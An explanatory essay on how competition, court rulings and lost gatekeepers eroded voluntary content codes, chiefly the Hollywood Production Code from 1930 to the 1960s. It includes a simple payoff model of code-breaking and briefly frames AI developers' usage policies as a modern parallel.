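# How competitive pressure erodes voluntary content codes, and what it means for AI labs

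## What a voluntary content code is and how competition can undo it

A voluntary content code is a set of rules about permitted content that firms adopt although no law requires them to. American film studios adopted the Production Code in 1930, enforced it from 1934 and replaced it in 1968. American comics publishers had the Comics Code from 1954 to 2011. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish similar rules. Their usage policies set out what customers may do with a model, and some developers have also promised not to train or release a model unless stated safeguards are in place.

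Such rules cost money to follow. A studio that cuts a scene, or an AI company that turns away a class of customers, may lose business to a rival that does neither. This competition weakened both the film code and the comics code. But courts, audiences and distributors also changed in the same years, so separating the effects takes some care.

### Codes, labels and company policies

The Government of Canada (1998) described voluntary codes as commitments that companies and associations make, without any legislative requirement, to influence or control behaviour. A research project at Industry Canada, then the federal business ministry, used a definition broad enough to include a single firm's written policy. These codes are voluntary only in the sense that no statute imposes them, and firms have often adopted them under threat of a boycott or legislation. *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital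 Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021) counts such cases as self-regulation.

An industry code, such as the Production Code or the Comics Code, binds competing firms to the same prohibitions, usually through a trade association. A seal marks the works that pass.

A label system forbids little or nothing. Reviewers give each work an age rating, and producers can make what they like if they accept the smaller audience that a restrictive rating brings. American films and video games are rated this way.

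A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can change it without asking anyone. Examples include AI usage policies and the internal code that the television network NBC had in the 1950s.

Competition affects each of these differently. Under an industry code, restraint puts no member at a disadvantage to another as long as all members comply. A company that adopts its own policy can lose customers from the day it takes effect, unless enough customers prefer a stricter supplier. With labels, competition puts pressure on the rating, because a producer can gain by getting a milder one for the same content.

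### Why firms adopt codes and why they break them

The most common motive for adopting a voluntary code is fear of legislation. Cusumano and colleagues compared films, video games, broadcasting, advertising, airline reservation systems and online platforms, and found that firms usually became serious about regulating themselves when they saw a credible threat of government regulation. An industry's own code is likely to be milder than a statute and easier to amend.

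Firms also share a reputation, and the American chemical industry is the standard example. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, a decade in which an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered when others were careless. Jennifer Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that associations had imposed them only in industries that citizens and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

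Gatekeepers are the businesses between producer and public that can refuse a product. The big film studios owned important theatres themselves, comics publishers depended on wholesalers, and many software firms today depend on app stores and payment companies. A gatekeeper may want a code so that it doesn't have to judge every work and has an answer for people who complain.

But most of these benefits reach every firm in the industry, including one that ignores the code. If the code prevents a censorship law, that firm avoids the law too. Maitland (1985), in *The Limits of Business Self-Regulation*, argued that self-regulation is undersupplied for this reason. Its benefits are public goods, so firms can free ride, enjoying them without helping to provide them.

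Maitland described a second difficulty, which does not depend on greed. A firm may be glad to comply if its rivals do, but it cannot know how strictly they will interpret their obligations. Firms in this position restrain themselves less than they would have been willing to agree to. They need evidence that their rivals are complying, whereas a firm that would cheat in any case needs to face a penalty.

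### A model of the decision

A small model makes the temptation easier to see. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a firm earns R from a product that carries the seal. Without the seal, a share s of outlets refuses the product. In the outlets that still take it, sales rise by a fraction m, because the product now contains something that audiences want and that complying rivals do not offer. The firm then earns (1 − s)(1 + m)R. Breaking the code pays when (1 − s)(1 + m) is greater than 1, which is the same as

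m > s / (1 − s).

If 70% of outlets refuse unsealed products, s is 0.7 and m must exceed 2.33. Sales in the remaining outlets would have to more than triple, which few products could manage. If only 20% refuse, m must exceed 0.25, which a moderately popular film or comic might achieve. The threshold falls because fewer outlets refuse, even if the content is no more daring.

Now add penalties. Let the trade association charge a fine F. Let the breach also raise the probability of restrictive legislation by p, and let that legislation cost the firm L. Breaking the code now pays when

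m > (s + (F + pL)/R) / (1 − s).

If the fine is 0.1R, a law would cost each firm 0.5R, and a breach makes the law 10 percentage points more likely, then pL is 0.05R. With s at 0.2, the required m rises from 0.25 to about 0.44. A firm whose m is 0.5 still gains from a breach, because it earns 1.2R and loses 0.15R to the fine and expected legislation, which leaves it with 1.05R. In an industry of ten such firms, the breach also costs the other nine a total of 0.45R in expected legislation. The defector has no reason to count that loss, which is the public-goods problem Maitland describes.

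The fine is also weaker than it looks, because a member can resign from a voluntary association, and King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties competitors may agree to impose on one another.

What one firm does alters the sum for the next. An outlet that refuses an unsealed product watches customers go to the outlet down the street, and if no scandal follows it has less reason to go on refusing. Suppose that s starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.1 with each defection, and leave fines and legislation aside. Five firms differ in how much they would gain from forbidden content:

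| Firm | Its own m | s when it decides | m it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | breaks the code |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | breaks the code |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 | breaks the code |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | breaks the code |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | stays |

At the start, only A could gain by leaving. If A's m had been 0.9, all five firms would have stayed, and an observer would have called the code strong. Penalties also tend to weaken as more firms leave, because an association can discipline one member more easily than four, and once legislation already looks likely, another breach adds little to the risk of it.

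A real code may survive the loss of a member or two, because some things work against the cascade. Forbidden content loses part of its extra appeal when several firms sell it, so m may shrink. A run of breaches can also bring legislation close enough that firms fear it and start complying again.

An unsealed product can be worth selling for an entrant, meaning a new competitor that never accepted the code, even when it isn't for a member. If s is 0.7 and m is 1, an unsealed product earns 0.6R. A member would give up 40% of its earnings by selling it instead of a sealed one. An entrant has no sealed product to give up, so it will enter if 0.6R covers its costs.

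### The routes by which a code weakens

The terms of the model help to sort the routes.

| Route | What changes | Is it competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Members lose sales to firms outside the code, and outlets grow used to unsealed products | Yes |
| Defection by a member | s falls, and so does the force of any fine | Yes, when the firm is after its rivals' customers |
| A substitute medium | R falls as the audience leaves; m may rise for content the substitute cannot carry | Yes, from outside the industry |
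| A changed audience | m rises, and outlets hear fewer complaints | No |
| Loss of the gatekeeper | s falls, perhaps suddenly | Not in itself |
| A weaker threat of law | pL falls | No |

One way to separate the effect of competition from that of changing tastes is to imagine that a single company made every film or every comic. If audiences came to want franker stories, that company would probably relax its rules even without rivals. But it would not have to respond to a newcomer's success, because there would be no newcomers.

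Loss of the gatekeeper is hard to classify because competition is only one possible cause. Outlets may stop refusing unsealed products because they compete with one another for customers, or because a court or regulator has broken the arrangement that made them refuse. The fall in s is the same in both cases.

These routes usually occur together. For example, when a change in taste makes forbidden content more profitable, fear that a rival will offer it first determines how soon a firm acts. In such a case, competition explains when the firm moves toward that content better than it explains why.

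### Evidence on sanctions and free riding

Much of the statistical evidence comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association set up in October 1989 to repair the industry's reputation. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes covering more than a hundred management practices. They chose their own targets and assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

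King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They took the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical facilities had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size and sector. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, as were larger and better-known firms. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the estimates they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that they found no benefit. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more fully.

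Later studies found mixed effects. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) corrected for firms choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69.3%, while a more cautious method put the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. An accident damages the firm's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. That may be why members kept their promise on accidents better than their promise on pollution, though neither result proves it.

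The nuclear power industry offers a contrast. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers credit with improving safety. King and Lenox point out that it covered fewer firms, that government regulation reduced competition among them, and that a public agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed it. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

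*Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), a wider survey by the bird-protection charity RSPB, fits this pattern. It scored 161 voluntary schemes on how ambitious their targets were, how far they met them and how many firms took part, and rated 82% poor on at least one of the three. Among schemes accompanied by other policies or backed by a credible threat of regulation, 34% scored medium or high on every measure assessed, compared with 8% of the rest. The RSPB campaigns for environmental law, and it could score fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three measures, so the gap between the two groups deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

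Cusumano and colleagues conclude that self-regulation works when firms find its costs manageable and the threat of legislation credible, and that firms facing very high costs would rather lobby or litigate. Firms may also accept self-regulation too late to prevent a law. American tobacco companies resisted serious limits on cigarette advertising through most of the 1960s. When a broadcast ban was already close, they offered to stop advertising on air altogether in exchange for immunity from antitrust law, but Congress banned the advertisements anyway. Cusumano and colleagues studied a small number of cases, chosen because they looked instructive, so their sample cannot show how often the pattern holds.

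Outsiders struggle to measure what a chemical plant releases, and King and Lenox suspect that effective sanctions have to come from outsiders who can measure it. Violations of a film or comics code are easier to detect, since a theatre manager, for example, can see whether a film carries a seal. The difficulty is finding someone who has both the power to refuse unsealed products and a reason to keep refusing them.

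## How Hollywood made the Production Code binding, 1930 to 1948

American film studios wrote a content code because they feared government censors. In 1907 Chicago gave its police the power to ban films they considered immoral or obscene. Theatre operators sued and lost. Pennsylvania created a state board of censors in 1911. Ohio, Kansas and Maryland soon did the same, followed by New York, Virginia and several cities. The boards applied different standards, so a film that passed in one state might need cuts in the next.

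The Supreme Court took away the studios' best defence in 1915, when it unanimously upheld Ohio's film censorship law in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio*. The Court treated film as "a business pure and simple", outside the protection of free speech. For decades, the ruling let any state or city censor films before the public saw them.

In 1922 the studios founded a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, and hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to run it. In 1927 the association issued a list of eleven subjects to avoid and twenty-six to treat with care, based on what local censors usually objected to. Producers mostly ignored the list. Nakkab reports in *Lights, Camera, Action! How Hollywood Avoided Eternal Federal Censorship* that they submitted only 21% of their scripts to the association in 1929. Meanwhile Congress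 was considering a federal censorship law, and Cusumano and colleagues report that legislators in 44 states had introduced more than a hundred bills for stricter regulation.

### Four years without enforcement

The association adopted the Production Code in March 1930. Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, and Martin Quigley, a Catholic who published film trade papers, wrote it. *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of the code in the 1950s, reproduces its three general principles. No film should lower its viewers' moral standards, so the audience's sympathy must never lie with crime or sin. Films should present "correct standards of life", as far as drama allowed. Films should not ridicule divine, natural or human law. More detailed rules covered crime, sex, profanity, costume, religion and other subjects.

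For the code's first four years, the studios largely ignored it. Doherty (2007), in *Hollywood's Censor*, a history of the code's chief enforcer, Joseph Breen, attributes this to weak enforcement and financial pressure. A small office called the Studio Relations Committee read scripts and gave advice. If it rejected a finished film, the producer could appeal to a jury of three other producers, each of whom might soon want the same favour. The Depression was also emptying theatres, which gave studios short of money a strong incentive to sell sex and crime.

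Breen, a former journalist and publicist, was running the committee by December 1933 and formally took charge in February 1934. In about two months he rejected six films, as many as his two predecessors had rejected in three years. Producers gave way on four and appealed the other two, and the juries overruled Breen both times. One of the two was MGM's *Queen Christina*, in which Greta Garbo's character spends three nights at an inn with a Spanish envoy. The producer, Walter Wanger, had submitted the script, listened to the committee's objections and filmed the bedroom scenes anyway. The film was playing in New York before the jury ruled.

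The same studios worked under the same code in these years and after July 1934, so the code's wording can't explain the change in their behaviour. Comparing the two periods cannot show which of the new penalties mattered most, because the association introduced them together, during a boycott and as the economy was starting to recover.

### The pressure on the studios

Catholics organised the boycott through the Legion of Decency, founded in late 1933. Its members signed a pledge, often in church, to stay away from indecent films. The trade paper *Variety* estimated that half of the country's 20 million Catholics would join. Nobody knew how many signed or how many kept their word, but Doherty finds that enough stayed away to reduce takings in cities from Boston to Los Angeles. The cardinal in Philadelphia told Catholics to avoid all films.

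Catholics were a minority, but they had influence for two reasons, according to Albert Van Schmus, who worked for Breen. They lived mostly in the big cities, where the industry had its most important audience, and they were far better organised than the Protestants, who belonged to many denominations. *Censorship and Self-Regulation* quotes his account.

The federal government was a second source of pressure. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, the Roosevelt administration was drawing up legally binding codes of business practice for whole industries. Sol Rosenblatt, the official in charge of the film industry's code, visited Hollywood in January 1934 and warned that it could expect trouble if it didn't face the facts. He said he opposed government control of film morals, but the trade press reported growing talk of writing Hays's moral rules into the federal code.

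Breen used both threats to try to frighten the studios into giving him real authority. He had helped edit the speech that set off the Catholic campaign, and he alerted a bishop that Roosevelt might intervene. By June 1934, the studios were frightened enough to give him that authority.

### How the 1934 system worked

On 13 June 1934 the association's board created the Production Code Administration, with Breen as its head. Every member company, and every independent producer who distributed through one, now needed the Administration's approval.

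The process began with a story or script, usually before the studio had cast the film or built any sets. Breen's staff wrote back with objections and suggested changes. The producer accepted some and contested others, and the two sides bargained until they agreed. Breen said that his staff spent three quarters of their time on story material. Early review suited the studios, because rewriting a scene cost far less than filming it again. The staff also asked for photographs of doubtful costumes, and when a studio sent one taken from a flattering angle, Breen asked for another taken from higher up. Copies of the correspondence went to New York, so that a producer could not hide a dispute from the head of the company.

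The staff then watched the finished film. A film that passed received a certificate, and the association's oval seal appeared with the opening titles. If the staff rejected it, the producer could appeal only to the association's board in New York. The board represented the companies' head offices, which had to worry about a boycott of everything they sold.

A member that broke the rules faced a $25,000 fine. That was small for an expensive film, a little over 1% of the $2 million that the producer Howard Hughes later claimed to have invested in one western. Losing financing and distribution was a heavier penalty. Banks tied their loans to Code approval, according to both Doherty and Nakkab, and the big distributors agreed not to release unapproved films.

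The largest studios also owned theatres. *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc*, Digital History's excerpt from the Supreme Court's 1948 antitrust ruling, reports that in 1945 the five major companies had interests in 3,137 of the country's 18,076 theatres, or about 17%. But in the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, one or more of the five had ties to at least 70% of the first-run theatres, which showed new films first and made the most money from them. In 38 of those cities, no first-run theatre was independent.

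The court measured film rental, the money that theatres pay to distributors, rather than the majors' share of ticket sales. Theatres in which the majors had an interest paid 45% of the domestic rental that the eight companies in the case received. Under the payoff model described earlier, if only those theatres had refused an unsealed film, it would have needed to earn about 82% more than usual in the rest to make up the loss.

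The number of theatres that really did refuse is harder to establish. Hughes alleged in a lawsuit that the association had forced more than 90% of theatres to show only sealed films. In *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc* (1946), Judge John Bright found that Hughes had not shown a single case of an exhibitor or distributor turning away a film because it lacked a seal, and that many unsealed films were playing around the country. Bright was ruling on a request for a temporary injunction, without a full trial, so his findings do not settle the matter, but the 90% figure is still best read as one side's claim. Unsealed films could be shown in the 1940s, though they would have had trouble getting into the best theatres.

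The Legion kept monitoring films after the 1934 settlement, and from 1936 its New York office published a rating for each new one, from A-I (unobjectionable for everyone) to C (condemned). A C rating was likely to bring sermons and pickets, and Catholics might press the local theatre not to show the film. Most studios therefore sent their films to the Legion before release, and often recut them. Breen's employers had a reason to keep supporting him, because the group that had organised the boycott was checking the results.

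### Evidence that it worked

Cusumano and colleagues report that 95% of American films were going through Breen's office by 1945, while producers had submitted 21% of scripts for review in 1929. The increase shows how completely the industry had accepted review, but not how much review changed the films.

A second figure from the same study is stronger evidence because it comes from outside the industry. New York's censors reported that the number of films they had to cut or ban fell by 70% between 1934 and 1940. Some of the fall might be due to the censors growing more lenient. Still, *Variety* reported in 1939 that state censors everywhere had less and less to do. The number of state boards stopped growing, and the threat of federal censorship faded.

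Compliance also cost less than the studios had feared. By the end of 1934, executives who had expected clean films to ruin them could see that box-office revenue had recovered strongly. Six-year-old Shirley Temple had replaced Mae West, known for her sexual jokes, as the leading star. Moral campaigners credited the cleaner films for the recovery. Doherty is more cautious, and suggests that the studios may simply have begun to earn a return on their expensive conversion to sound.

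Even at the system's height, a seal made trouble with local censors less likely but did not prevent it. In 1945 Breen approved *Scarlet Street*, in which a man murders his mistress and another man goes to the electric chair for it. Breen accepted the ending because guilt drives the killer mad. Atlanta's censor banned the film anyway. Breen testified in court for its producer, Walter Wanger, and a local judge lifted the ban.

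### What the code kept off the screen

A code can be effective and still do harm. The Production Code prohibited any sexual relationship between black and white characters. It also banned "sex perversion", which meant homosexuality, and kept abortion and drug addiction out of films. Some of these rules hid the existence of certain people without protecting audiences from any harm.

The code also required producers to treat other countries, their institutions and their prominent citizens fairly. Breen's office used this rule to stop Warner Bros. from making a film about Nazi concentration camps, and the policy prevented other anti-Nazi films as well. The industry kept an important subject from the public because it wanted to avoid offence.

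The code also forced smaller changes to films that did get made. In Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, a husband shoots his wife and escapes punishment. In Alfred Hitchcock's 1940 film, she dies by accident, because the code did not allow a murderer to go free and live happily. Some film-makers thought the restrictions made them more inventive. The director Edward Dmytryk later said that having to hint at forbidden things usually improved a scene. That may be true of a love scene, but it did not help studios whose films the code blocked entirely.

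Breen had wide discretion. He once told a new member of staff not to bother reading the text, because "I am the Code!" The principle about divine, natural and human law was broad enough to cover almost any objection he might raise. So film-makers and audiences gained something when enforcement later weakened, even if the Legion saw it as a loss.

### *The Outlaw* and *Duel in the Sun*

Two films of the 1940s have a reputation for defying the code and making a fortune. Both, in fact, received seals.

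*The Outlaw* was a western about Billy the Kid, produced and directed by Howard Hughes, who had made his money in oil drilling equipment and aircraft. In 1941 Breen refused to approve it because of the way it displayed the breasts of its star, Jane Russell. Hughes appealed. The board officially supported Breen, then appointed a committee to find a compromise. Doherty describes this as the first time the board had given ground in such a dispute. Hughes cut about forty feet of film, less than half a minute of screen time, and got his seal that May on the condition that the association approve all the advertising. (Bright dates the certificate 23 May; Doherty gives 15 May.)

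State censors demanded further cuts and Twentieth Century-Fox became reluctant to distribute the film, so Hughes shelved it. In 1943 he opened it at a single San Francisco theatre, to full houses and with advertising he had not submitted, and then withdrew it. He did submit his advertisements for the general release in 1946. The association approved most of them, including 187 of the 202 photographs, but rejected others, among them eleven that falsely promised the film exactly as Hughes had shot it. Hughes used rejected material anyway and went to court to stop the association from taking back the seal.

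Hughes argued that the whole system was an illegal conspiracy against competitors. Film lawyers quoted in Variety's *Hughes-MPAA May Bring Test Of PCA Legality* (1946) considered this the code's first test under antitrust law. Judge Bright ruled against Hughes in June 1946. He thought the distributors' agreement not to handle unapproved films was a reasonable restraint given its purpose, and held that Hughes could not keep the benefits of the seal while breaking its conditions. Variety's *Johnston Office Laying-off 'Outlaw' Situation Because of Hughes' Crisis* (1946) reported in July that the association had been about to revoke the seal when Hughes crashed his plane in Beverly Hills. The association revoked it later.

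The film drew crowds, and Hughes claimed it had broken box-office records in Atlanta, Richmond and Norfolk. Those records are poor evidence of what a film could earn without a seal, because they date from before the revocation and in all three cities the Loew's theatre chain had refused to use the disputed advertisements. Hughes clearly valued the seal, since his contract with the distributor, United Artists, required one and he sued to keep it.

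Other studios did not follow Hughes's example. Darryl Zanuck, the head of production at Twentieth Century-Fox, wrote to Breen that the advertising campaign was a disgrace to the industry. Doherty judges that Hughes's defiance probably strengthened the code because it was so extreme and his circumstances were so unusual. Hughes had his own fortune and could survive years of delay that would have bankrupted most of his rivals.

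*Duel in the Sun*, a western that David Selznick produced, had a seal when it was released, although popular accounts often say it did not. Modern Screen (1947) quotes the certificate that Breen issued in December 1946, and Time's *Duel over Duel* reports that Selznick had the association's approval before the release. According to the film channel TCM, he shot one dance scene three times to satisfy the code.

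Selznick had not shown the film to the Legion of Decency, and he blamed a strike that delayed the prints. The Catholic archbishop of Los Angeles warned that Catholics could not see it with a free conscience, and the city's Protestant federation also complained. Selznick removed the dance altogether. Time's *Company Manners* counts 46 places where he made cuts before the Legion raised the film to a B, meaning objectionable in part. It became one of the most popular films of 1947. Its success shows how large an audience there was for films at the limit of what Breen would approve, but not that breaking the code was profitable, since Selznick had his seal from the start.

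## How the Production Code lost its hold, 1948 to 1968

Two Supreme Court rulings weakened the penalties behind the Production Code. A 1948 ruling led the big studios to give up their theatres, and a 1952 ruling extended free speech protection to films. Over the same period, television took away much of the cinema audience, and theatres began showing more imported films. In 1953 United Artists released a comedy that the code office had rejected, and it became one of the hits of the year. The industry then loosened the code in stages and abandoned it in 1968.

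### The antitrust ruling

*United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948) outlawed block booking, the practice of selling films to theatres in packages that a theatre had to take whole. The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide what should happen to the studios' own theatres. Over the next few years, all five companies that owned large chains agreed to separate from them, starting with Paramount and RKO. Loew's, the parent company of MGM, did not complete its separation until 1959.

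The ruling mattered to the code because the companies that had accepted the code also owned the theatres most important to enforcing it. Harrison's Reports (1954), a weekly for theatre owners, wrote that a film without a seal could not play in the country's important theatres before the separation, but that exhibitors could now choose for themselves. The weekly was siding with its readers against the studios, and Howard Hughes had been unable to prove in court that theatres refused unsealed films. But no big distributor had yet offered theatres a film that Breen had rejected outright, so there were few refusals for Hughes to cite.

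Harrison's Reports argued that producers had needed to be more careful under block booking, which obliged theatres to play everything a producer made. Once block booking ended and theatres could pick their films, a producer could make one for adults and sell it only to the theatres that wanted it.

The studios' trade association, by now called the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), also thought the separation important. Its annual report for 1955, which Motion Picture Daily (1956) quotes, called the loss of the theatres "a severe test" for the code office, but described defections as "a rare few". The office's figures support that description, since it approved 210 features from member companies in 1955, only slightly fewer than the 230 in 1945.

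### Television and imported films

During the Second World War, as many as 90 million Americans went to the cinema each week. Attendance had halved by the mid-1950s, according to Koppes's *Show Stoppers*, a history of film censorship as a business matter. About one household in ten had a television set in 1950, about two in three by 1955, and nearly nine in ten by 1960. Cinema had other new rivals for people's evenings too, so television does not explain the whole fall.

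Television had its own code, which was stricter than Hollywood's, and this gave the studios a reason to sell what people couldn't see at home. In the payoff model, R fell and m rose. Yet in 1951, with audiences already shrinking, the MPAA tightened the code by spelling out more forbidden words and subjects. To win customers back, the studios at first relied more on wide screens and 3-D, which broke no rules.

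Imported films competed more directly because they played in cinemas. According to Koppes, they rose from 19% of the major companies' features in 1946 to 43% in 1956. The majors often submitted their imports for approval, so most of that growth did not in itself challenge the code. The code office passed 45 foreign features from member companies in 1955, up from 14 in 1945.

The imports that mattered more for the code came from new, small distributors outside the association. Vittorio De Sica's *Bicycle Thieves* reached American theatres in 1949. Two Swedish films with nude scenes, *One Summer of Happiness* and *Summer with Monika*, did well enough in 1955 to bring a wave of similar imports. Hollywood was also supplying fewer films (the code office's total approvals fell from 390 in 1945 to 305 in 1955), which probably made it easier for importers to book theatres.

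### The free-speech ruling

One of these entrants, Joseph Burstyn, won the case that made film a protected form of speech. He distributed *The Miracle*, a short film by the Italian director Roberto Rossellini about a peasant woman who believes she is carrying a holy child. New York's authorities licensed the film, then withdrew the licence, calling the film sacrilegious. Burstyn sued, and in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for him and abandoned its 1915 view that films were merely a business.

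The Court left film censorship in place, and state boards went on banning films. But a distributor could now hope to get a ban overturned, and a legislature considering a new censorship law had to expect a challenge. These changes lowered pL in the model.

The industry's attitude to censors changed too. The big studios had never tried to overturn the 1915 ruling, and Koppes suggests that the ruling may have helped them, because the danger of outside censorship made it easier to keep order within the industry. By January 1954 the MPAA was asking the Supreme Court to declare state censorship unconstitutional, in a joint brief with Ohio's theatre owners. Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin (1954) reports one of their complaints, that more than half of the films on Ohio television had either never gone before the state's censors or were running without the cuts that theatres had to make.

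### *The Moon Is Blue*

The test of the code came from a 1951 Broadway comedy by F. Hugh Herbert. In the play, Patty O'Neill, a young actress, meets an architect at the top of the Empire State Building and goes to his apartment for dinner. She talks frankly about seduction and her virginity, but no seduction takes place. She turns down a proposal from a middle-aged womaniser and ends up engaged to the architect.

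TCM's *The Moon Is Blue*, which draws on the code office's file, shows that Breen's objection went beyond the words "virgin", "seduce" and "mistress", which are what people remember about the dispute. He told Paramount in June 1951 that the humour came almost entirely from "a light and gay treatment" of illicit sex and seduction. The code said that films must not present low forms of sexual relationship as accepted or common. Breen gave Warner Bros. the same answer in December, and neither studio made the film.

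Otto Preminger, who had directed the play, took it to United Artists. The company had no theatre chain to protect, and it had to attract independent producers because it distributed their work. Preminger deferred his salary in return for 75% of the profits and complete artistic control, except that the contract required a film the code office would pass.

In January 1953 Breen called the script "unapprovable". Preminger and Herbert met his staff, pointed out that the play had toured the country without public protest, and went ahead. They made one change the office wanted, having the young couple disapprove more clearly of the older man's behaviour. Breen rejected the finished film in April, and the MPAA's board upheld him on 15 May. United Artists then dropped the clause about the seal and released the film that summer.

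United Artists was still a member of the MPAA when it defied the code, and it left two years later over a different film. The association's own records contradict the common claim, repeated in an essay on TCM's page, that the company resigned in order to defy the code. The MPAA counted United Artists as a member until the end of 1955, and on the last day of 1953 a United Artists vice-president was still writing to the MPAA's president to complain about how the association judged advertisements.

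Theatre chains were divided over *The Moon Is Blue*. Loew's and RKO refused it in some regions, and Fox West Coast turned it down because the Legion of Decency had condemned it. But United Paramount and Stanley Warner took it in New York and New Jersey. United Paramount, Stanley Warner, RKO's theatres and Fox West Coast had all belonged to studios before the antitrust ruling, so independence from a studio made it possible for a chain to show the film but did not guarantee that it would.

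Catholic leaders campaigned against *The Moon Is Blue*. Cardinal Spellman of New York called it "an occasion of sin", and the archbishop of Los Angeles had a warning read at every mass. The armed forces banned it, as did censors in Maryland, Ohio and Kansas. Boards in New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Massachusetts approved it. In Birmingham, Alabama, the police chief cut a scene in a taxi and barred anyone under 21. Police in Jersey City seized a print and arrested a theatre manager, then arrested him again when he showed the film in January.

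In December 1953, Baltimore judge Herman Moser overturned Maryland's ban on the film and remarked that the Production Code would be "plainly unconstitutional" if it were law. A Kansas judge also ruled in the film's favor.

Reported earnings for the film differ because some figures count all ticket sales and others count only the distributor's share, after theatres keep their part. A United Artists advertisement in Motion Picture Daily (1953) put ticket sales at more than $8.5 million in 21 weeks, at over 3,300 theatres in the United States and Canada. Harrison's Reports put the distributor's expected share at about $4 million. TCM ranks the film fifteenth at the box office for the year.

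According to the same advertisement, the film had taken 81% more in 68 cities than *High Noon*, a hit western that United Artists had released in 1952. If 81% is a fair estimate of m, releasing the film without a seal paid as long as the theatres that refused it normally brought in less than about 45% of a film's earnings. The 81% figure is probably too high, because United Artists chose the comparison and part of the extra business came from publicity about the ban. Producers couldn't count on as much free publicity once unsealed films became common.

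A second defection followed within months. Hughes, who by then controlled RKO, released *The French Line*, a 3-D musical, after the code office had refused it a seal because of Jane Russell's costume and dance. The film took $57,000 in six days at one theatre in St. Louis, a record for that theatre. The Film Bulletin compared this with the fine for releasing an unsealed film, which was still $25,000, as in 1934. RKO would receive only part of the $57,000, but it could still sell the film in the rest of the country.

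Most of the industry held firm. Seven companies reaffirmed their support for the code in January 1954, and the MPAA's board had recently upheld the code office against Paramount, one of its largest members, over profanity in a war film, *Cease Fire*. But Samuel Goldwyn, a veteran producer who had helped to start the code, wrote to the MPAA's president, Eric Johnston, asking him to update it. In the letter, which Harrison's Reports printed, Goldwyn said he thought audiences had grown up since 1930 and warned that more producers would bypass the code if it didn't change.

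### *The Man with the Golden Arm*

Preminger's next film for United Artists starred Frank Sinatra as a card dealer addicted to heroin. Geoffrey Shurlock, who had succeeded Breen when he retired in 1954, was more lenient, but the code banned drug addiction as a subject, however a film treated it. United Artists had invested about $1 million in the production, and its contract allowed it to withdraw if the film failed to get a seal. Instead, it announced in November 1955, before the code office had ruled, that it would release the film with or without a seal, and theatres began to book it.

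The MPAA's board confirmed the refusal on 6 December, and United Artists resigned. The association's by-laws required six months' notice, and Motion Picture Daily (1955) reports that Johnston met the company's executives two days later to discuss whether United Artists was still a member. The MPAA eventually dated the resignation to 6 January 1956. United Artists rejoined later in the decade.

This time the big theatre chains showed the film. TCM's article *The Man with the Golden Arm* cites a New York Times report that Loew's and other large circuits were defying a code office ban for the first time. Loew's, which had not yet fully separated from MGM, had kept *The Moon Is Blue* out of some of its theatres in 1953 and had seen rival chains do good business with it. The change fits the cascade in the payoff model.

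The Legion of Decency also declined to support the ban. It gave the film only a B rating, although it had condemned every previous film that the code office refused. A year later, Shurlock's office approved *Baby Doll*, about a young wife whose husband has agreed to wait before sleeping with her, and the Legion condemned it. Not all religious leaders supported the condemnation. The seal offered less protection against a Catholic boycott now that the Legion might condemn an approved film or spare a refused one.

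United Artists later called the film a "spectacular" success. The Harvard Crimson's *Movies and Morals* (February 1957) adds *I Am a Camera* to the unsealed films that had made money. The popularity of Billy Wilder's *Some Like It Hot* (1959) is not good evidence that defying the code was profitable, because the film may well have had a seal, though popular histories often list it among the unsealed hits. There is a dated refusal and a failed appeal for both of Preminger's films, but the usual story about Wilder's has neither.

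### Releasing films through subsidiaries

A company could also keep its MPAA membership and release an unsealed film through a subsidiary. Columbia's agreement with the MPAA barred it from distributing films without a seal but did not mention subsidiaries. Columbia bought Kingsley, a distributor of foreign art films, in 1956 and used it to release *And God Created Woman*, a French film starring Brigitte Bardot. United Artists bought a similar distributor, Lopert Films, in 1958. Within ten years all the major studios were handling foreign art films.

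MGM went further in 1966. It had financed *Blow-Up*, Michelangelo Antonioni's film about a London photographer, but Shurlock refused the film a seal because of its nudity and sex scenes. MGM released it anyway under the name Premier Productions, which it invented for the purpose.

These arrangements gave the studios a share of the market that entrants had opened, without a fine or a public break with the association. They also suggest that the seal still had some value, since a studio that no longer cared about it would not have needed to hide behind another company.

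### How the association loosened the rules

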